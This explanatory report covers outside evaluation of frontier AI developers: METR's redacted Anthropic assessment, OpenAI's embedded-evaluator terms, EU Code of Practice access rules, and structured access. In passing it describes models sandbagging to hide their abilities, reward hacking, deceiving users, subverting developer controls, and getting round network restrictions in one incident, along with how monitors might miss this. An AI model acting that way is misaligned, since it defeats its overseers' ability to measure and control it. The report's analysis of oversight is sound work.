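METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested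 that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

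That is a better reason for the redactions than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a report warning that AI development is speeding up would defeat its own purpose if it showed other companies how to speed up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which ones were needed for safety. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so careful readers might have drawn different conclusions from it.

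METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether a finding depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can use the table to see where they have to trust METR, which most redacted documents don't let them do, but it can't replace a second expert reading the full version.

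METR's access to a private document may have produced the most useful finding. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

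The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. No test of Claude, however deep, could have revealed this omission, because the fault was in what the company had written about its models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. METR also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In an earlier review, published in May, METR had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic still gave METR access for the later review, which is some evidence that an evaluator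 doesn't always lose access after an unfavourable report.

### The four agreements at OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. He argued that outsiders need these evaluators to verify that AI developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

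OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals. The table below combines that announcement with Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's account of its terms, and further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The general payment policy comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

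| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the model's internals | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitors | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
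| Staff and duration | Six people for four months | Interpretability researchers, for a first phase | A first phase on one training run; preliminary agreement on the test of monitors | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some researchers | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning text; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety documents |
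| Payment | OpenAI's 2025 policy is to offer payment, which assessors can decline | As for Apollo | As for Apollo | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | One report under Transluce's editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
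| Disputes | OpenAI's common procedure for oversight and disputes | As for Apollo | As for Apollo | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee |

Models often learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, the training in which they earn rewards for good results. METR will choose its own priorities within the run and can sample from the checkpoints, so it will be able to put new questions to the model, which it couldn't do in the Hugging Face investigation.

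If Apollo's six staff work full-time, they will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, far more than METR spent on its three engagements combined. They will look for subversion in training, in tests and in the company's everyday use of its models. They will then assess whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it, since a model might misbehave without writing down its plan.

By contrast, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company whose findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers is closer to a specialist supplier than to an auditor, though Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI safer.

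### What Transluce can see and what it can publish

Transluce can read the models' raw reasoning text, which OpenAI's customers can't see. It can compare that text with the score from OpenAI's test and count the cases the test got wrong.

However, the agreement forbids the evaluator to publish results about internal-only models. Suppose it finds that a released model deceives its users in 2% of tests and an internal one in 12%. The public report could include only the 2% figure. This might be tolerable for the bank, since its agent uses the released model. But anyone worried about what AI does inside OpenAI would not see the 12% figure, which matters more to them, and the risks of internal use were a main reason for embedding evaluators.

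OpenAI has reasons to keep unreleased models confidential. Published test results could show competitors how capable its next product will be, and a model under development may change before anyone outside the company uses it. Delaying publication would address both problems better than banning it. METR's report on early 2026 drew on tests of companies' internal models, and each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose, so publication is possible in principle.

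The pilot is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier terms. According to excerpts, the contracts OpenAI described in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything and to treat everything a non-public model produced as confidential. Transluce now has editorial control, though OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions. It will also report what further access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its findings, and will describe its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations.

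The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People outside management will therefore see evidence that the public doesn't, including the hypothetical 12%. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a model's release until safety concerns were addressed. A delay would not by itself stop OpenAI from using the model internally, and during internal use the committee might be the only outside reader of the results.

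### Employee-like access

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Critics agree, and much of their case is about limited access to staff and their conversations. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find questions they didn't know to ask.

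Under Apollo's terms, for example, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning would therefore have good reason to say nothing, though one with a routine explanation might not mind.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks in October. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Some such rule is sensible because an engineer can misremember, and a published error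 would damage both organisations. But a rule requiring Apollo to seek a second source and give OpenAI time to reply would also deal with mistakes, and Apollo wouldn't need OpenAI's attestation to publish claims it couldn't establish independently.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety employees, and the three then said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He knows from the inside how such an investigation works, but he may also have a grievance about being fired.

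OpenAI answers that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing specific safety claims. It also says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Security is presumably another reason for limiting access, since an evaluator with an employee's access could leak the same confidential information an employee could.

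These are fair arguments for starting small, but the access still isn't like an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises AI companies made to the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomes the pilot, which OpenAI didn't have to run, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader access, though they haven't settled the terms. Those terms will be a better test of whether the pledge still stands.

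Anthropic has also only partly kept its promise. During eleven weeks there, METR had access to internal data, interviews and a private risk report. But the work began on 12 August, before Amodei made his promise, and ended on 29 October, while he had committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic has already let an evaluator investigate a question that was awkward for the company, and OpenAI has published terms for a larger number of evaluators, but neither has yet given outsiders the standing access of an employee.

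### The pilot against a fuller standard

Charnock and colleagues published their recommendations in September, before OpenAI's announcement, drawing on industries where inspectors already work on site, such as nuclear power, meat production and banking. Most of the recommendations would be familiar to staff at the bank, which has had examiners in its offices for years.

| Charnock and colleagues recommend | OpenAI's pilot |
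|---|---|
| Assessing alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents | Largely covers alignment and monitoring; no assessor has permissions as its main subject |
| The same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers, with reasons for any refusal | Some of the same resources; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
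| Continuous assessment, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents | Fixed periods of six weeks and four months for Transluce and Apollo; a follow-up with Transluce in 2027 |
| A detailed public report at least every three months | Two reports from Apollo's four months; one from Transluce |
| Editorial control for the evaluator and a narrow right of redaction for the company | Editorial control for Transluce; redaction of any non-public information; a ban on its internal-only results |
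| A senior employee who answers for the company's response, with serious concerns going to the board | Transluce can take disputes to executives and a board committee |
| A public plan from the company for acting on the findings, with progress reports | No heading for this among OpenAI's published protocols |

The pilot does best on reporting, since Apollo's two reports would meet the quarterly standard and both Apollo and Transluce can describe the limits of their work. It does worst on continuity. A company keeps changing its monitors and training new models, so a finding from December may no longer hold in March. An evaluator who leaves after six weeks also can't check whether the company fixed the problems the evaluator found.

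The first round left out permissions, which would have been a natural subject. An agent that can't reach the internet can't break into another company, even if it tries to and the monitoring is poor. The Hugging Face incident began when models got round that kind of restriction.

Continuous access would have more drawbacks for companies than the recommendations may suggest. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site evaluators could accidentally see trade secrets and take up staff time, and that companies may fear evaluators will discover improprieties. They propose supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site and requiring a cooling-off period before they can join a competitor. OpenAI's protocols already include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These protections make the risk of leaks a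 weaker argument for refusing longer stays.

The recommendations would also make evaluators more dependent on the company. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and it decides whether to allow a second assessment. An evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to soften its criticism. Declining payment, as Transluce has, removes one source of pressure but not this one. A multi-year agreement that the company couldn't end because of an unfavourable report would reduce that pressure.

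### When a clean report is informative

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make this access produce useful results. The objection in its title is reasonable, since an evaluator can spend months in a company's office, read thousands of documents and still be able to say little about whether its models are safe. The blue team in the sandbagging game had the models' weights throughout but recommended deploying a model that was hiding its abilities.

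A favourable report is good evidence only if an unsafe company would have been unlikely to get one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's monitoring is sound. An evaluator gives sound monitoring a clean report 95% of the time. If it would also clear faulty monitoring 70% of the time, a clean report raises the reader's confidence to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%

which is hardly worth the visit. If the evaluator would clear faulty monitoring only 20% of the time, confidence rises to 83%. Deeper access helps only so far as it moves the 70% towards the 20%, and skill, time and freedom to choose what to examine may move it just as much.

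Testing the evaluators too would show readers which kind of evaluation they are looking at. A company could plant a few known faults in its monitoring, such as an agent whose activity no monitor covers, and publish how many the assessors found. Someone independent would have to choose the faults. Auditing games already do this with models. METR's March pilot found real faults that Anthropic didn't know about, which is weaker evidence of the same kind.

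Who chooses what evaluators examine also matters. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is sensible because new problems are most likely to appear there. A review would be less reassuring if the company picked a run it already knew was free of problems. Transluce will review only selected tests, but it has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Readers could then give less weight to a report that found no problems if OpenAI had refused the requests most likely to expose one.

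Access can therefore produce good evidence, though it does not guarantee it. Without access, even skilled evaluators cannot answer some questions. METR, for example, could not have found the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's risk report if it had been able to read only one of them.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An evaluation can also be accurate without leading to any change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

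Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 (86%) of them, the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. A slightly larger share of findings, 40 of 211, influenced government policy in some documented way, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

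The 86% is the share of warnings with no documented response, not the share that companies ignored. It would include any flaw that a developer fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. Some findings from the summer of 2026 may also have been too recent for a response to appear. Companies have little incentive to announce that an outsider found a dangerous fault, so they probably acted on more than the remaining 14%. Public documents don't show how much more, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust a company.

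Most of these evaluations took place outside the companies, so the study can't show whether companies would respond more often to embedded evaluators. Casper also co-authored the paper by Charnock and colleagues and led the 2024 paper that argued for deeper access, so the two sets of recommendations aren't independent. Both call for formal follow-up. The Belfer study bases this recommendation on a comparison with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

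OpenAI has shown that a developer can document its response to outside assessors. Before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked assessors to review how it had estimated the harm that someone could do by fine-tuning them. OpenAI changed the process in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. This took some effort from a few staff and didn't require giving anyone new access.

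An embedded evaluator could also check whether the vendor's fixes worked. If METR had returned to Anthropic in June with the same attacks it used in March, it could have reported how many still worked. The public could then have learned whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses, even if Anthropic had announced nothing.

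## What the EU Code of Practice and other rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let evaluators into their offices. Six sets of rules and promises now bear on that choice, but only some are legally binding.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it compels | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most advanced models, if they sign | Access for outside evaluators; reports to the EU's AI Office | In use, but signing is voluntary |
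| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | All developers of such models on the EU market | Information and access for the European Commission | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, logging duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Record-keeping; disclosure of logs to authorities | Originally due on 2 August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay |
| AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators | Evaluators and developers that adopt it | Nothing by law | Voluntary |
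| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A yearly audit; a published safety framework | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Nothing by law; the companies promised to hire auditors | Voluntary; deadline 31 December 2026 |

### What signatories owe evaluators

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers whose models could cause harm on a very large scale, which the law calls systemic risk. Developers can show they meet these duties by following the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Its safety chapter tells them to always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

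A developer that doesn't sign the Code can demonstrate compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* noted that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. They may still feel some pressure from the Code, since Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) used it to assess eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies.

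Before releasing a model, a signatory must normally have qualified outsiders test it, in addition to running its own tests. It must give those outsiders:

- adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results;
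- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most risks and methods;
- enough computing power and engineering support, including help in finding bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

This covers much of what ordinary customers have lost, such as raw reasoning text, but doesn't mention older versions of a model. The signatory also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, so it can't quietly train a model to pass their tests.

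After release, signatories must still give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version, including its reasoning text if available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing. This appears to combine the two protections that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, promises not to sue and not to suspend accounts.

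Evaluators must also meet some conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. They must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, but the company can't normally use it to delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company can delay publication longer in exceptional cases, for example if publishing would materially increase the risk.

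These protections cover only evaluators whom the company has accepted under its own published criteria. An academic who tests a model from an ordinary account can't rely on them. They also apply only to models on the market, so they would not override OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models.

### When a signatory can skip outside testing

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the two models that could materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks.

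This is sensible for a small, cheap model that is less capable than one already on sale. But a model that sandbagged could more easily meet the benchmark condition, and the missing outside test might have been the one that caught it. The reference model may also be a weak standard, because it may never have had an outside test itself. Any model released before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

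The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A search and a test of 20 business days each would take eight weeks in total. A company that releases models more often than every eight weeks would do better to keep evaluators under standing contracts, and a regulator might reasonably ask why it had none.

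### How much access is "appropriate"

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An evaluator and a company could disagree about what this requires, each with real evidence and a plausible reading of the Code. For example, an evaluator might ask for activations to check whether a model is sandbagging, and cite the probes in the sandbagging game. The company could cite the stronger results from fine-tuning in the same game and conclude that activations are useful but not necessary.

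The definition of best practice also gives companies some influence over the standard, because it refers to the methods that developers accept as best. If every leading developer stopped offering log probabilities, each could more easily argue that best practice didn't include them. During the drafting, industry lobbyists asked for more flexibility and less emphasis on grey-box and white-box access.

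However, another part of the Code favours evaluators. It requires all tests, including those run by outsiders, to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to bring out a model's abilities and reduce the risk that it deceives the testers. The Code gives fine-tuning as an example. A company that refuses to let outsiders fine-tune its model should therefore have to explain how they can meet the standard without fine-tuning.

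### Three access levels

In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues tried to turn this wording into terms a company and an evaluator could put in a contract. They proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Inputs and outputs, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning text, filters that can be turned off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, sampling controls, log probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, full access to the filters |
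| Information | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Settings for tools and sampling, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What evaluators can do | Find obvious faults by sampling | Build and repeat their own tests, attack safeguards more precisely | Look for hidden abilities and sandbagging inside the model |
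| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |
| Matching term in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

They match AL1 to best practice partly because companies already gave evaluators black-box access before release. They also reason that the Code requires signatories to provide reasoning text and a model version with few safeguards after release, and that providing these before release should cost about the same and carry similar risks.

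Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach", based on access that companies have already provided. OpenAI offered fine-tuning and log probabilities in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters. The companies have since withdrawn some of these features from ordinary customers, but the precedents show that they can supply them.

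AL3 went beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's work on the internals of OpenAI's models may already have changed that, in which case parts of AL3 could soon count as state of the art.

The most doubtful part of Charnock and colleagues' scheme is the claim that AL1 is the minimum under the Code. AL1 includes no fine-tuning, although the Code names fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities. Using a helpful-only version removes refusals but doesn't necessarily prevent sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues themselves caution that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

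The levels are most useful as a shared vocabulary. A company can choose different levels for different things, so a contract could combine AL2 access to the model with AL1 information about its training data. If the evaluator published both levels, readers would know roughly what it had been able to test.

### A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluators have often had far less than the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues cite the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had for a week or less, at most a quarter of that time. Anthropic released the model in September 2025, after the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models had begun but almost a year before the Commission could enforce them.

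Suppose an evaluator needs three days to adapt a hacking test to a new model, four to run it and two to read the transcripts. The evaluator then finds that a broken tool caused half of the failures and spends four more days rerunning the test, bringing the total to 13 working days. An evaluator with five working days of access would lose it halfway through the first run, while one with 20 would have seven left to investigate unexpected results.

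A short visit also makes other kinds of access less useful. A company could hand over hundreds of pages about its training data and safeguards, but an evaluator with five days would have little time to read them.

The 20-day figure is only an example of what suits most evaluations, so a shorter test doesn't automatically break the Code. A company could argue that an evaluator reusing a well-tested set of questions needs less time than one designing a new experiment. Longer access also takes up the company's staff and can delay a release, and the model may change so much during the 20 days that the evaluators test something different from what customers receive. Giving evaluators the final version for the last few days would reduce that problem.

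### The Commission's power to test a model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer hasn't supplied enough information. This power applies whether or not the developer has signed the Code of Practice. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

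This is the firmest right of access in the table. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to request information, obtain access and recall models apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They cover Meta, which did not sign the Code, as well as the companies that did.

But only the Commission can use the power. An evaluator that a company has turned away can't invoke it, though the Commission could appoint that evaluator as one of its experts. The Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules that set out the procedure for choosing experts and the detailed conditions for their work. If those conditions allowed an expert only a few days of API access, the expert would have the same difficulties as the evaluators of Sonnet 4.5.

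The Commission can also learn about access without running its own tests. Each signatory must send the AI Office a report on a new model, including what access and resources its internal and external evaluators received. If the internal team could see the model's activations and had eight weeks, while the external team had only an API and one week, the AI Office could ask why. The public may see only a summary of the report.

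### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist, and says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and AVERI among the other founding members and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

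AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are testing. Charnock and colleagues report that it also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

No developer has to accept these terms, but an evaluator can put them in a contract, or use the checklist to report which conditions a developer met, as Transluce plans to do after its work at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes evaluations as governed by confidential contracts negotiated case by case, so the public would learn something new even from a list of unmet conditions.

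AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore negotiate a well-paid job at a company while testing its model. The standard requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the company under test owns them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also can't remove the pressure on evaluators who hope to be invited back.

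*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's members more broadly, because many of them share staff, board members and funders with one another or with the AI industry. These ties are a reason for caution but don't show that any particular report is biased. METR, for example, publicly criticised the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports. The gaps in the employment check are easier to fix, for example by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and wait before joining a company they have assessed.

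In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set some firmer limits in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter rules out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, evaluators that have other significant business with those companies, and payment that depends on the findings. It applies only to embedded work, and it too relies on companies agreeing to its terms.

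### Whether a deployer has a right to logs

The bank probably won't benefit directly from most of this, because it is a customer and not an independent evaluator. But if it builds its own agent on a vendor's model, it can request information under the Code's transparency chapter. According to Zacherl's unofficial online edition of the *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must answer such a company's requests for the information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits and to comply with the AI Act. They normally have 14 days to respond and can protect trade secrets. The chapter covers information about the model but doesn't mention records of what the model did for a particular customer.

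The AI Act itself regulates logs only for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A bank's customer-service agent that answers questions about fees would probably not count as high-risk, but the logging duties would apply if the bank used the agent to assess the creditworthiness of customers in the EU.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The vendor and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

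The words "under its control" are a serious limitation for the deployer. If the vendor holds the only copy of the logs, the bank has no duty to keep them and no general right under the Act to demand them. An authority, however, can obtain them from the vendor with a reasoned request. The system's instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs, but this helps the bank only indirectly.

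The bank is in a better position if it builds the credit-scoring system itself. It then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and its suppliers must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. The bank could ask for logs when negotiating that agreement. But Article 12 doesn't list the fields that most systems must record, so a log might satisfy the article without recording approvals.

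The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties apply, a bank that wants logs has to get them through its contract. It should also use its contract to get logs for agents that aren't high-risk.

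### Auditors in Illinois and at the White House

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

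The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to have an independent auditor check each year whether they followed it. This audit may involve little or no testing of their models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that companies are audited against their own standards. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation.

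A company can therefore make its audit easier by promising less. The framework has to describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risks, but the safety policies that Charnock and colleagues quote in their September paper make only qualified promises. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google use them "as appropriate". If the frameworks for Illinois use the same words, an auditor would struggle to find that a company had broken its promise, even if no outsider had tested its latest model.

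The audit could still catch a company that broke a specific promise in its framework, such as a commitment to test every new model for biological risks before release. The state's attorney general could then seek a penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Even $3 million is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, so embarrassment may be the stronger deterrent.

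Under the White House Accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois requires any audit. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

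Hiring an auditor is also a much smaller commitment than giving the auditor access. A company could meet the December deadline with a contract that let the auditor read policies and interview managers but not query a model. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. An auditor hired on 31 December would have 19 American working days before 31 January, one fewer than the 20 that the Code considers suitable for most evaluations of a single model.

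## Structured access: deeper testing without handing over the model

Even if a law or contract requires a provider to let outsiders test its model, the provider will still worry about what they take away. Under structured access, the model stays on protected servers and outsiders use it through an interface that allows only chosen operations. An evaluator could examine the model's internals without working in the company's offices or receiving a copy of the weights. Most of the necessary hardware exists, and Google has tried the approach on one of its smaller models, though only for tests in which evaluators send prompts and read replies.

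### From controlled release to a research interface

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) presented the idea as an alternative to publishing AI systems openly. A developer would let people use a system at arm's length, limit what they could do with it, and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get round the limits. The aim was to keep dangerous abilities from spreading while letting people use the safe ones. An ordinary commercial API can do that, so a provider can practise structured access and still give auditors very little access.

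In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager asked what researchers would need from such an interface. They drew up a taxonomy of access, reviewed which kinds earlier studies had used most, and interviewed AI researchers. They found that poor access to models often held research back, but that the access required varied greatly by research area. They recommended a "research API" that would give outsiders the minimum access their work required. This should suit providers, since many projects would never need access to a model's internals, but it suits auditors less well because someone looking for an unknown fault can't always say in advance what the search will require.

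*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists requirements that draw on the same research. The table compares them with what the leading providers offer in late 2026.

| What researchers asked for in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control over how the model samples its words | Gone from the most capable models; some cheaper and older ones still allow it |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI's self-serve service takes no new customers and will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027 |
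| Versions without safety measures | Vetted users can get fewer safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and the life sciences |
| Families of related models | Providers sell several sizes, until they retire them |
| Information about training data, computing power and internal tests | Some evaluators get part of it by contract |

Fine-tuning has become harder to get. According to *AI labs can boost external safety research*, OpenAI let a few academics fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023 and later offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o. According to the same source, Google has released the weights of its Gemma models but has not offered fine-tuning or deep access to its frontier models. Researchers can develop a test on an open model like Gemma, but the result won't show a bank how Gemini behaves.

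### One test, step by step

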